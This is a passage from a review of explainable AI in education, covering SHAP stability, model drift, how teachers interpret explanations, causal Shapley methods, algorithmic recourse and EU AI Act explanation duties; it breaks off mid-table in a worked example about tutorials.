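Tiukhova, Vemuri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Learning Analytics*, tracked SHAP rankings over three academic years, 2018/19 to 2020/21. They used website records from two compulsory first-year courses at a Belgian university, each with about 660 to 720 students a year. Eight kinds of model predicted whether a student would pass the exam, using 16 features such as total time online, the number of sessions and how evenly the student spread the work.

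For each pair of consecutive years, the researchers applied the earlier year's model to both years' students and compared the feature rankings. They then retrained the model on the later year and compared the two models' rankings on the same students. The table averages the results over the eight kinds of model. Random rankings would share half of their top eight features and have a rank correlation of about 0.

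| Course and years | Top eight shared, same model | Top eight shared, after retraining | Rank correlation, same model | Rank correlation, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy, 2018/19 and 2019/20 | 93% | 82% | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Accountancy, 2019/20 and 2020/21 | 91% | 70% | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Global Economics, 2018/19 and 2019/20 | 90% | 76% | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Global Economics, 2019/20 and 2020/21 | 91% | 77% | 0.81 | 0.56 |

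Between 9 and 14 of the 16 features had a significantly different distribution from one year to the next, but these differences alone changed the importance rankings little. Retraining changed them much more. Most of the change in rankings therefore came from changes in how the features related to the outcome, changes in the correlations among the features, or noise.

None of these comparisons included a model retrained on another sample from the same year, so it is unclear how much of the change was noise. But the accountancy results suggest that some of it was real. The overlap after retraining was lower when the comparison included the first full pandemic year, and retraining significantly improved the accuracy of five of the eight models. In Global Economics, retraining rarely made a significant difference to accuracy, yet about a quarter of the top eight features changed.

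Naive Bayes, a simple model that estimates each feature's relation to the outcome separately, generally produced the most stable rankings. This may be because the weight it gives one feature does not depend on which correlated features are included.

Total time online was the only feature that stayed in the top eight for every kind of model in both courses and all years. Tiukhova and colleagues suggest that teachers use stable features to advise students. But time online is a broad measure of effort, so a course team would not know from it what to change. More specific features, such as reading forum posts or starting work on the first day of the week, were stable only in some courses or years.

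Privacy rules often prevent universities from sharing records like these, so *Real Enough to Matter?* (Tiukhova, Meller and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on artificial students, generated by three programs trained to produce similar statistical patterns. Rankings again agreed most when the model stayed the same and least after retraining, and total time online was again among the most stable features. Because the artificial students were modelled on the original ones, these results do not independently confirm the earlier findings.

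In the real records, rankings agreed more closely between years with similar COVID-19 conditions, but the artificial records showed no consistent difference. The researchers suggest that the programs that generated the artificial records missed the effect because they had no marker for the pandemic and its influence was spread over many features, and that the original effect may also have been small. The program that best matched the real distributions was not the one that best reproduced the list of stable features, so a university should be cautious about using artificial records to judge whether a ranking would hold under new conditions.

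*Real Enough to Matter?* also describes work by Tempelaar and colleagues, who found that predictors stayed much the same while a course kept its design but changed when the design did. A course team that redesigns its teaching because of a ranking may therefore make that ranking outdated.

### A prediction service in Siberia

Kustitskaya, Esin and Noskov (2025) examined Pythia, a system in regular use, in *Model Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models for Predicting Learning Success*. Siberian Federal University developed it in 2023 to show staff which students are at risk of failing a course. One of its models uses profile data, such as age, funding and past grades. Another adds weekly clicks and marks from course websites.

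The researchers measured changes in each feature with the population stability index, which sorts students into bins and compares the share in each:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of students in bin *i* in the two periods. The index is 0.04 if the share who attend regularly rises from 50% to 60%, and 0.27 if it rises from 50% to 75%. Analysts conventionally treat values below 0.1 as negligible and values of 0.25 or more as significant.

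Profile data were stable between 2018–2021 and 2023. Only three features exceeded 0.1, and the profile model's performance declined only slightly. The website data changed more, with half the features exceeding 0.1 between autumn 2022 and autumn 2024.

The website model for autumn semesters also did much worse on new students. It flagged 99% of at-risk students in tests on 2022 data, but only 58% in autumn 2023 and 69% in autumn 2024. Kustitskaya and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted, meaning it had learned accidental patterns in the 2022 data. Changes in how individual features were distributed are unlikely to be the main reason, because none had reached an index of 0.1 by autumn 2023, when the model did worst.

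They also used a version of SHAP that divides a model's error, instead of its prediction, among the features. In week 14 of spring 2022, a feature that averaged the forecasts for a student's separate courses reduced the error. A year later, the same feature slightly increased the error. Most website features showed a medium-sized change of this kind, but almost no profile features did. This analysis compared new records with those used for training, so overfitting may account for part of the change. Removing the least stable features and simplifying the model improved its predictions only slightly.

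Kustitskaya and colleagues attribute much of the instability to the courses. Teachers design their course websites differently, and only 5 of the university's 21 schools had online versions of more than half their courses. Comparing a student's clicks and marks with their group's average gave more stable features than scaling them between the group's lowest and highest values.

This pattern is inconvenient for a curriculum team because the stable features were mostly ones that nobody can change, such as age and past grades, while the unstable ones included study habits and other activity that a team might influence. Even the profile model's performance score in autumn was 16% to 20% lower for first-year students, who had no university grades yet.

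### From the class to one student

An importance ranking that holds every year may still not describe a particular student. Saqr and López-Pernas (2024), in *Why explainable AI may not be enough*, argue that explanations in education describe an average because they come from the data of all students. They accept that this average may work for most students, but object that it misses how students differ. They used explanations of single predictions to examine students whose achievement the model had predicted wrongly.

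Their tutorial *Individualized Explainable Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of such an explanation for a student whose predicted grade was 64.9, compared with an average prediction of 68.5. Few and irregular forum contributions lowered the prediction by about 5 points, and many sessions raised it by 1.1. The student also read far fewer forum posts than average, which raised the prediction slightly, although reading the forum was associated with higher grades in the healthcare courses.

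An explanation of a prediction about one student may not describe how that student learns, because the model applies patterns it learned from many other students. For example, students who study more may generally get better marks, but one student may study most in the weeks with the hardest material and get their worst marks then.

Saqr, Cheng and López-Pernas (2024) trained a separate model on each student's own data to predict how well that student managed their own learning. The models' accuracy and most important features varied greatly between students, and the order of features in the ordinary group model did not match any student's. Requiring the whole order to match is a strict test, since ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Models trained on one person's data are also likely to be noisy, so exact matches would be rare even among similar students.

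The objection is more serious for a tutor than for a course team. A new syllabus affects the whole class, so the team does need an average, but it should be the average effect of the change rather than the average importance of a feature.

### When an effect carries over

Effects can also differ between settings. Pearl and the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of **transportability**, which sets out when a causal finding from one setting applies in another. An analyst needs a credible estimate of the effect in the original setting and a causal diagram that marks where the two settings might differ. The analyst can then use the diagram to determine whether the effect in the new setting can be calculated without a new experiment and, if so, what data from that setting the calculation requires.

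Suppose a randomised trial at one university finds that weekly tutorials raise the pass rate by 12 percentage points among students without a paid job and by 2 points among those with one. Only 20% of its students have jobs, so the average effect is 10 points (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2). At a second university, 80% have jobs. If this is the only relevant difference, tutorials there should raise the pass rate by 4 points (0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2). The general rule for this case is

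$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

where the asterisk marks the new university and *z* is the group a student belongs to. The trial supplies the results within each group, and the new university's records supply the size of each group.

To avoid repeating the trial, the second university must assume that tutorials work equally well for similar students in both places. If its tutors are less experienced, the estimate of 4 points may be wrong even if the university counts its students with jobs accurately. The tutorials must also not affect which group a student is in. Grouping students by quiz marks from after the tutorials would require a different formula, because the tutorials may have changed those marks.

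A feature ranking cannot replace the trial in this calculation, because it contains no effect to carry over.

### What a stable ranking is worth

Supporters of feature rankings can reply that stability is still useful evidence. If total time online ranks high in two courses, three years and eight kinds of model, its rank is not an accident of one sample. Tiukhova and colleagues also give a practical reason to look for stable features. European law restricts interventions without students' explicit consent, so teachers often have to base their advice on patterns among past students, which makes sense only if those patterns last.

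The reply is right about noise, and a course team with limited time should investigate a stable feature before one that appears in only one year. This fits Cohausz's view in *When Probabilities Are Not Enough* that predictive models are a first exploratory step towards causal explanations of student success.

But a confounded association can be stable too. In the earlier homework example, unrecorded preparation gave homework a slope of 0.6 when its effect was only 0.1. If preparation varies by the same amount in every intake, every year's records will give about the same slope. The association with time online may be stable for a similar reason, since motivated students probably study more every year.

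A stable slope is better evidence of a causal effect if the suspected confounder has changed. Suppose the university tightens its entry requirements, and the variance of preparation among its students falls from 1 to 0.25. The slope for homework should fall from 0.6 to 0.3 (0.25/1.25 + 0.1) if preparation explains most of the association, but stay at 0.6 if each point of homework raises the exam score by 0.6. The university could learn more from that one change than from ten similar years, if it did not also change the homework or the exam.

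## What teachers and administrators do with explanations

In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) studied how university teachers read explanations of predictive models and make decisions based on them. They first trained a separate model for each of nine courses to predict which students would pass, and arranged the courses in five pairs with known differences. Two pairs compared an online course with a flipped classroom, where students watch lectures before coming to class. The other three compared courses with different ratios of quizzes to videos, English and French versions of one course, and two runs of a course with pass rates of 8% and 71%.

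The researchers hoped the explanations would reflect these differences, but the importance scores depended more on whether they used LIME or SHAP than on the course. The comparison of five explanation methods described earlier had a similar result.

### Which explanations educators trusted

The researchers then interviewed 26 university educators in technical subjects, using the first five interviews as pilots. Each of the other 21 played a professor comparing two courses and saw three unlabelled explanations for each course. Two came from LIME and SHAP. The third was a decoy, which the researchers had made wrong on purpose by presenting signs of passing as signs of failing. The percentages they report imply these choices:

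| Course | Trusted SHAP most | Trusted LIME most | Trusted the decoy most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped classroom | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The educators chose the decoy 12 times out of 42, or 29% of the time, when random choices would have produced about 33%. Only three of the 21 trusted the same method for both courses. (The paper's descriptions conflict on whether numerical analysis or geomatics relied more on quizzes, so the contrast between those two reveals little about teaching style.)

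Swamy and colleagues suggest that educators trusted whichever explanation fitted their existing beliefs, but their own check supports this only weakly. Before seeing the explanations, the educators named the features they expected to indicate passing or failing, and these agreed with the explanation they later trusted in only 26% of cases. Experience with the methods may not help much in choosing between explanations, since Krishna and colleagues found that data scientists often use rules of thumb when explanations disagree.

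Eighteen of the 21 educators still proposed at least one change to a course. For example, after learning that the time students took to answer a quiz question correctly was an important sign of failure late in the course, several concluded that the late quizzes moved too quickly to complex questions and suggested starting with easier ones. That may be right, but slow answers could also reflect poor preparation, which easier opening questions would not fix.

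The interviews show that explanations prompt ideas, which is a much weaker result than the researchers' conclusion that explanations are useful for improving course design. The study had no comparison group that proposed changes without seeing the explanations, and nobody tried the changes on students. The educators also struggled with the lack of clear causal statements. They found it hard to accept that time spent on videos could be important for predicting success even if watching more didn't contribute to it.

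### Conflicting reasons

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Vinitra Swamy's 2025 thesis, examines how readers respond to conflicting explanations. Fifteen learning scientists considered three students, each assessed by two sources. The sources gave slightly different reasons for the first student, very different reasons for the second, and different predictions for the third. Participants saw the same material twice, attributed once to two teaching assistants and once to two models.

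Participants' trust in the assistants stayed about the same across all three students, but their trust in the models fell as the disagreements grew. Three participants could not imagine two models of the same design agreeing on a prediction for different reasons, though this happens easily. In the thesis, five versions of one course's model, trained from different random starting points, all had accuracy near 98%, but the importance of time spent on videos in week 10 was 0 in one version and 0.34 in another.

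For the second student, one source gave reasons a teacher could readily act on, and the other's reasons were harder to use. When the sources were teaching assistants, 11 of the 15 participants trusted the one with the usable reasons, either alone or along with the other. Participants sometimes chose an intervention based on a model's reasons even when they did not trust the model. A course team might likewise use a ranking of features to pick the one that is easiest to change, whether or not changing it would help.

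### Advice written by language models

Few students can read a SHAP plot, so researchers have begun to use language models to turn importance scores into advice. *illuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) does this in four steps. A model uses data from the first five weeks of a course to predict whether a student will pass, and an explanation method scores the features. A language model then selects which reasons to report, guided by a theory of explanation from the social sciences, and rewrites them as short feedback with suggestions. In one set of instructions, the language model is told to prefer "causes" that are unusual, recent and within the student's control, so the system already treats important features as causes when it writes the feedback.

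The researchers asked 114 university students to imagine that the explanations concerned their own performance. The students preferred the language model's versions 89.5% of the time. This preference is real but smaller than it looks, because each choice offered three of these versions and only one ordinary explanation. Students choosing at random would have picked one of the language model's versions 75% of the time.

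Students then picked one of ten actions for the following week. They most often chose to study more regularly (200 responses) and to attempt more problems (147). Only 10 responses were for answering quizzes faster. Most planned to work on the coming two weeks of material, and many also chose to review the previous two.

To estimate the benefit, Swamy and colleagues trained a second model of the same type on six weeks of data, raised the values of the features that matched each student's chosen action, and recalculated the predictions. Predicted performance rose by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the explanation method. They present this as a sign that the explanations can improve performance.

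The simulation cannot show that, because the second model was trained on the same kind of records as the first. If regular students passed more often, for whatever reason, the model's prediction will rise for anyone whose regularity goes up. In the earlier homework example, such a simulation would show a gain of 0.6 points when the real gain was 0.1.

The largest simulated gain came from a counterfactual method, but advice chosen to change one model's prediction would naturally do well on a similar model. Only a trial with real students could show whether the advice works. The researchers cite one attempt, by Hur and colleagues, to base real interventions on explanations, and report that it produced limited learning gains compared with expert feedback.

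### An instructor who challenged the model

A teacher who knows the course may notice problems that other readers miss. In *Towards Transparent and Trustworthy Prediction of Student Learning Achievement*, Duan, Bo and colleagues built a model with the instructor of an American computing course. They used the records of 131 students to predict final exam scores from two earlier exams, lab marks, lab attendance, exercise scores and time spent on exercises.

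SHAP showed that higher exercise scores lowered the predictions of three of the four models. The instructor accepted that more time on exercises could lower a prediction, since strong students finish quickly. But he could not believe that doing well on exercises hurt students in the exam, and he doubted that such models should be used to identify weak students.

His objection led the researchers to examine the data, and they found no clear positive relationship between exercise scores and exam scores. With the instructor, they replaced the two exercise features with one, exercise score per minute. This new feature raised predictions in all four models, and the instructor found the results more trustworthy. Three of the models also became slightly more accurate, with the best one's typical error falling from 12.5 to 11.8 points on a test set of about 39 students.

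The explanation was useful because it gave the instructor something specific to question. It is less clear whether the new feature is better for teaching. A student could double the new score by finishing the same exercises in half the time, which few instructors would recommend. The new feature also removed the puzzling result without showing what had caused it. The original models already contained two exam marks, so a negative weight on exercises did not mean that exercises did harm. Among students with the same exam marks, those with higher exercise scores may have needed more practice to earn those marks.

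Duan and colleagues then suggest harder exercises for strong students, on the grounds that these students earned lower exercise scores. The data hardly support this. Students who scored above 90 on the exam averaged 382 points on the exercises, and the six who scored between 51 and 60 averaged 380. The researchers did not test any of the course changes they proposed.

### Whether readers mistake importance for cause

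The instructor had read a negative SHAP value to mean that exercises do harm. Some participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of how non-experts use different kinds of explanation, similarly assumed that importance scores were causal. One, thinking about health, said that "you could target the biggest factors".

Tešić and Hahn found the same tendency with counterfactual explanations in the experiments mentioned earlier. Participants rated how strongly they would recommend that Tom, a friend who wanted a higher salary, take actions such as getting an advanced degree, buying an office plant or renting a penthouse. Some saw an AI system's prediction of Tom's salary along with an explanation, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if he had rented a penthouse. They recommended the actions more strongly than participants who saw only the prediction, but did not think the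 factors predicted salary any better.

In a second experiment, with 271 people, a warning helped. Some participants read a note stating that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations did not identify actual causes. Their recommendations fell to about the level of people who had received no explanation. But they saw the note again just before answering each set of questions. A dean who reads a similar caution once, in the appendix of a report, may not remember it when making budget decisions.

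The best recent evidence on importance scores comes from *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026). The researchers first interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. All nine could identify the most important features, but four also assumed that a feature's score showed whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the prediction, which it does not.

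They then ran an online experiment with 316 people, half of whom saw importance scores. Some questions could be answered from the scores. For the others, such as what an applicant should change, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Two groups practised with a chatbot beforehand, but nobody could use it during the test.

| What participants received with the scores | Correct when the scores held the answer | Correct when they did not |
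|---|---|---|
| A brief note on what the scores mean | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| The note and a chatbot that explained the scores' limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| The note and a chatbot that also supplied a more suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

With only the note, people recognised an unanswerable question less than a third of the time. The chatbots made people more cautious, but participants who had used them also answered more of the answerable questions correctly. Even with the better chatbot, about a third of the unanswerable questions misled them.

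These questions were about how the model behaves. A course team also has to draw conclusions about its students from the model, and the experiment did not test that. It did show that people want to draw such conclusions. Among the questions to the chatbot that importance scores could not answer, the most common kind was about what to change.

Adding more charts to a dashboard may not help either. When the nine interviewees saw three kinds of explanation side by side, several used the extra ones to confirm a mistake they had already made.

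### Whether fluent text makes it worse

Even before people used language models to explain importance scores in words, it was unclear whether the scores helped people make decisions. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, found that the scores gave people little help in one task and sometimes led to worse decisions.

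Well-written text can lead people to trust a model more than they should. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by He and colleagues in which 306 people judged loan applications. People who could discuss a system's explanations with a language model trusted the system more, even when its predictions were wrong. Suh and colleagues propose that language models should instead challenge explanations by pointing out where the methods behind them disagree or rest on doubtful assumptions, but they have not yet tested this.

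In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found that polished accounts of SHAP values did not improve judges' accuracy on any of five tasks, and in one task made unreliable predictions harder to spot. But the judges were language models standing in for human readers, and the subject was household electricity use. In the first task, judges who had the SHAP values and the model's error statistics were right 41.7% of the time without the written account and 39.2% with it, not a significant difference. The account did not significantly raise their confidence either.

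None of these experiments measured whether fluent text makes people more likely to mistake importance for cause. It plausibly could, since "you failed because you studied irregularly" is easier to believe than a bar on a chart. But the chatbots in *Explanation Navigator* also used a language model, and they reduced misreadings. Explaining the limits of the scores probably matters more than how fluent the text is.

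### School leaders and policymakers

Nobody appears to have tested how the people who make the largest decisions, such as head teachers, deans and ministry officials, read importance scores, or whether the scores change what they fund. The participants in these studies were university teachers, learning scientists, students and members of the public. The thesis reports that consistent explanations matter most to a school principal, with a rating of 4.8 out of 5, but that rating came from learning scientists who imagined themselves as the principal. Wisconsin's schools have years of experience with risk labels, but these are predictions, not explanations.

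Findings about teachers may not carry over to ministers. A teacher can compare an explanation with the students in the room and reverse a small change within weeks. A minister is more likely to see someone else's summary of the explanation, and a new funding formula is hard to withdraw. But ministries can employ analysts who know the difference between a prediction and an effect.

### What European law requires of an explanation

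Some institutions will soon have to provide explanations whether or not they find them useful. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Evaluating learning outcomes is high-risk even when the results are used to steer a student's learning, so the category probably includes many early warning systems.

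Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an institution makes about them based on a high-risk system's output. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly and stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much. The results from *Explanation Navigator* suggest that a list of scores with a brief note would not enable most readers to do this.

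These duties do not yet apply to education. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses in education (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter of the Act, but it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so students may be unable to rely on it before December 2027.

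Suppose a university refuses a student a place on an advanced course because a model predicts a low grade, mainly on the basis of poor attendance. To explain the decision honestly, the university would tell the student that it relied on the prediction and that attendance weighed heavily in it. The student could then point out that the attendance record is wrong, or that illness caused the absences. This explanation would serve its legal purpose even if attendance had no effect on grades, so the university could not cite it as evidence that compulsory attendance would raise grades.

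Article 86 also covers only decisions about individuals. If a faculty board rewrites a course because of a feature ranking, the article does not require the board to explain the ranking or show that the new course works better.

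## Whether explanations can be made fit for decisions

Because readers tend to interpret importance scores causally, some researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the scores. Others replace the scores with advice about what to change, or use them only as the first step of a causal study. Each approach fixes a fault but needs causal assumptions that must come from outside the student records.

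### Scores that respect the order of causes

Standard SHAP adds features in every possible order. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. An early cause then gets credit for all the predictive information it shares with later features, and those features get credit only for what they add. Knowing that age precedes education is enough to rule out some orders, so the analyst doesn't need a complete causal diagram.

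Frye and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, race and native country ahead of features such as marital status and occupation. Sex had fairly little importance under ordinary SHAP but the most under the new method, because it predicts so much about the later features.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change a different part of the calculation. They ask what the model would predict if someone set a group of features *S* and let the other features respond:

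$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

One example is a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. One day in October and one in December had temperatures of about 13°C and similar predicted rentals. Standard SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based on temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of the prediction to the season, because the season affects the temperature, and 13°C is cool for October but warm for December.

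The analyst must supply a partial causal order and judge whether features at the same level influence one another or share a confounder. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, computes both kinds of score but still requires the user to enter the causal order.

The two courses with three homeworks show what these methods can fix. In one, each homework builds on the last, while in the other, homework only records preparation and has no effect on the exam. The table gives the score for Homework 1 in the week-3 model, for a student one point above average on that homework.

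| Method | Each homework builds on the last | Homework only records preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SHAP | 0 | 0.25 |
| Asymmetric Shapley, in date order | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Causal Shapley, with any confounding declared | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Actual effect on the exam | 0.576 | 0 |

In the first course, the asymmetric score equals the homework's true effect, which standard SHAP misses entirely. In the second, the homework has no effect but receives the same asymmetric score. Date order alone does not distinguish a homework that improves students' later scores from one that only predicts them.

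Causal Shapley values avoid part of this mistake if the analyst declares the confounder. They still give Homework 1 a score of 0.25 because the model uses it, and they measure how setting a feature would change the model's prediction, not the exam score. In the first course, they also underestimate the effect, because averaging over all feature orders assigns part of it to later homeworks.

### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

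Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, address a different error. They imagine a doctor who measures a patient's blood glucose to find out whether the patient has diabetes. The patient has eaten breakfast despite instructions not to, and the reading follows this equation:

$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + \text{noise}$$

*G* is the glucose reading and *C* is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast. *Y* is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest. One breakfast has no effect on whether someone has diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values make a high-carbohydrate breakfast look as if it protects against the disease.

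Suppose the reading is 133. If the patient ate 50 units of carbohydrate, the equation implies about an 81% chance of diabetes. If the patient ate 70, the chance is only 15%, because the breakfast accounts for more of the reading. The doctor should use the breakfast's carbohydrate content to interpret the test, but should not prescribe bigger breakfasts to lower the risk of diabetes.

This is collider bias, because breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose. It could also arise if a university gave its students a quiz to find gaps in algebra, and a random half of them took a harder version. Among students with the same mark, those who took the harder version are less likely to have gaps. A model that predicts gaps from the mark and the version would therefore associate the harder version with fewer gaps, even though taking it does not improve anyone's algebra.

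In cc-Shapley, short for "causal context Shapley", the importance of feature *Xⱼ* alongside a group of other features *S* is

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

The method averages this quantity over the possible groups, with the usual Shapley weights. The analyst observes the feature under study but imagines setting the others. If someone sets the glucose reading to 133, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes. Knowing what the patient ate then reveals nothing about diabetes, so breakfast scores zero. Glucose remains important, and its score still accounts for breakfast.

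Martin and Haufe also simulated patients whose body mass index (BMI) raised their risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI look protective, and cc-Shapley corrected the sign. On real data about eight proteins with a known causal diagram, cc-Shapley removed some apparent reversals. Neither test measured whether people made better decisions with the scores.

The method requires a causal diagram and assumes no hidden confounders. In some simulations, an algorithm recovered the diagram from the data, but Martin and Haufe say that finding a valid one often requires expert knowledge. The calculation is also slow, because it needs two models for each combination of a feature and a subset of the other features. For the 16 features in the Belgian courses, that would be about a million models. Faster approximations may help, but Martin and Haufe did not study them.

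The more basic problem for a course team is that cc-Shapley does not intervene on the feature under study. In the earlier example with hidden preparation, it would still attribute 0.6 exam points to each homework point, although the effect is 0.1. Even if the university recorded preparation, it would attribute 0.35, halfway between the association and the effect.

This is deliberate, because a doctor wants glucose to count as relevant even though it does not cause diabetes. Martin and Haufe compare their method with do-Shapley, which intervenes on every feature and measures the actual outcome. Do-Shapley gives both breakfast and glucose a score of zero. That is the right answer for someone deciding what to change to affect the outcome, but it would not help the doctor make a diagnosis.

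All these methods need at least part of a causal diagram, which a feature ranking cannot supply. A team with a reliable diagram and the necessary records could directly estimate the effect of the one change it is considering, without dividing credit among all the features.

### Changing the prediction and improving the outcome

Counterfactual explanations seem better suited to decisions because they identify a change that would alter the prediction. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) study recourse, the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, they argue that these explanations can still be poor advice, even for someone who only wants a different prediction.

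In their example, a bank grants a loan if an applicant's salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. A counterfactual explanation might recommend a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to the balance, and the two changes together would be enough. The recommended raise was too large because the explanation treated salary and savings as independent.

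Such advice can also fail. A model might recommend growing rice at a higher altitude, but moving the field uphill would also lower its temperature, which could cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the recommended features is generally guaranteed to work only if those features don't affect any others.

One proposal is to search for the least demanding set of interventions that changes the prediction once their effects have spread through the causal model. This requires knowing which features affect which others, and how strongly. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a later method that needs only the causal diagram, not the strength of each effect, and finds actions with a high probability of working.

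A loan applicant may only need to change the prediction, since the bank acts on it, but a student has to pass the exam itself. In *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), König and colleagues call recourse meaningful only if it improves the outcome as well as the prediction.

In the earlier homework example, five more homework points would raise a student's predicted exam score by three points but the actual score by only half a point. If many students raised their homework scores to improve their predictions, those scores would also become a worse sign of preparation, and a retrained model would give them less weight.

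### Two education systems from 2026

*Localized Actionable Explainability for MOOC Dropout Intervention Using Clickstream Learning Analytics* (Ouassil, Jebbeari and colleagues, 2026) turns SHAP values into messages for people taking large online courses. Its model predicts dropout from four weeks of activity. For each learner with a predicted risk of at least 50%, the system finds the changeable feature that raises the risk most, then looks up a message for it in a table. A learner who has attempted few problems, for example, would receive a suggestion to try one or two. The researchers wrote the table themselves, drawing on earlier literature, and call its messages candidates for instructors to review.

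The system generated 13,237 messages for its test data, and about 75% concerned navigation, such as opening the next item in the course. The navigation feature behind most of these messages ranked only tenth in overall importance. Three of the top four features measured average daily activity, for which the table has no message. Attempting problems in the first week ranked fifth, but none of the messages told learners to practise.

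Ouassil and colleagues suggest that their treatment of correlated features contributed to the imbalance. They had removed a measure of how many kinds of activity learners did in week 2 because it was almost identical to the navigation feature, which then represented both. The message a learner received could therefore depend on which of the two features the analyst kept.

Two learners in the data had identical records, so they had the same predicted risk (96%) and the same SHAP values. One dropped out and the other did not. The system would have sent them the same message, although their needs may have differed. The final model also used all four weeks of data, so a message about week 2 would have arrived at the end of week 4.

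In *Prescriptive Learning Analytics for Student Dropout*, Hidayat, Afuan and Jannah trained a model to predict dropout on university students from 2018 to 2021 and tested it on those from 2022. They used counterfactual explanations with three tiers of constraints. The first tier selects students with a predicted dropout risk between 60% and 80%. The second allows changes only to current behaviour, not to past grades or background. The third allows activity to rise but not fall. A further limit keeps each change within the normal range for students who stay.

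The researchers generated 384 scenarios for 96 students. The predicted risk fell in 372 of them, by an average of 12.7 percentage points. The most common recommendation, in 281 scenarios, was to increase the pace at which students used course materials. The pace is activity in the second half of a semester divided by activity in the first half, so a student could also raise it by doing less at the start.

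The constraints prevent absurd advice, such as studying less to reduce the risk of dropout. But Hidayat and colleagues set the direction of each change without estimating its effect. If a model has learned a misleading association, the recommendations that the constraints allow may still be ineffective.

The features the system may change also contribute little to its accuracy. The full model found 85% of dropouts, while a model using only behavioural data found 31%. Almost all the dropouts the full model found were no longer actively enrolled, so advice to use the course website more would probably have come too late.

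Neither study measured a student outcome. Ouassil and colleagues counted messages, and Hidayat and colleagues recalculated predictions. Both papers describe their systems as decision support, which is reasonable, but neither provides evidence that the support works.

Asking staff whether an explanation matches their experience is a useful check, but it cannot replace measuring outcomes. Talamás-Carvajal and Ceballos-Cancino, in *Use of SHAP values for identifying differences in behaviors for subpopulations*, found that SHAP explanations of dropout matched the experience of mentors and tutors at a Mexican university. But tutors' experience reflects the same associations as the model, and the researchers leave measuring the effects of the university's support programmes to future work.

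### From a ranking to a causal diagram

Cohausz proposes using explanations to decide what to investigate, then interpreting the patterns with social science. The analyst first uses LIME or SHAP to find influential features, then searches for the smallest change that would alter the prediction. Finally, the analyst consults earlier research, draws a causal diagram and fits a regression based on it.

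Cohausz illustrates the need for the last step with a student who takes a course alongside three others. All three add to the student's workload, but two of them also teach related skills. An explanation might show all three as harmful, and removing one of the two useful courses might be enough to change the prediction. The causal diagram shows that it would be better to advise the student to drop the course that only adds to the workload.

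To test the framework, Cohausz created records with 26 features for 10,000 artificial students. LIME missed two features that affected dropout only in combination. The regression recovered their joint effect, but only because Cohausz knew how the data had been generated and added the combination. The test shows that the last step can work when the analyst starts with the right theory, but it doesn't show that analysts can find that theory in real records.

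In 1,738 real registrations for a computer science course at the University of Mannheim, planning to take the later of two exam dates was strongly associated with dropping out. Cohausz argues that students may forget material in the extra two months and suggests encouraging them to choose the first date. But the students who choose the later date may already be behind. If so, moving them to the first date could make more of them fail.

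The framework also puts mediators into the same regression as the earlier causes, which risks the overcontrol bias described above. Cohausz acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the framework's conclusions help students.

### One decision from start to finish

In the Milwaukee course, early homeworks ranked high for most of the semester. Suppose a similar course has 400 students, 67% of whom pass, and the team running it sees the same pattern and considers offering extra tutorials from week 2.

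The ranking is about homework scores, but the team would be changing tutorials. The team's hypothesis should therefore be that inviting students to a weekly tutorial from week 2 will raise the pass rate from 67% to 72%. The team should also state what the tutorials would replace, since they take time that could be spent on something else.

Next, the team draws a causal diagram of what affects tutorial attendance and exam results. The course offered optional tutorials last year, so the diagram also shows how to analyse the records from them.

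| Factor | Place in the diagram | What to do |
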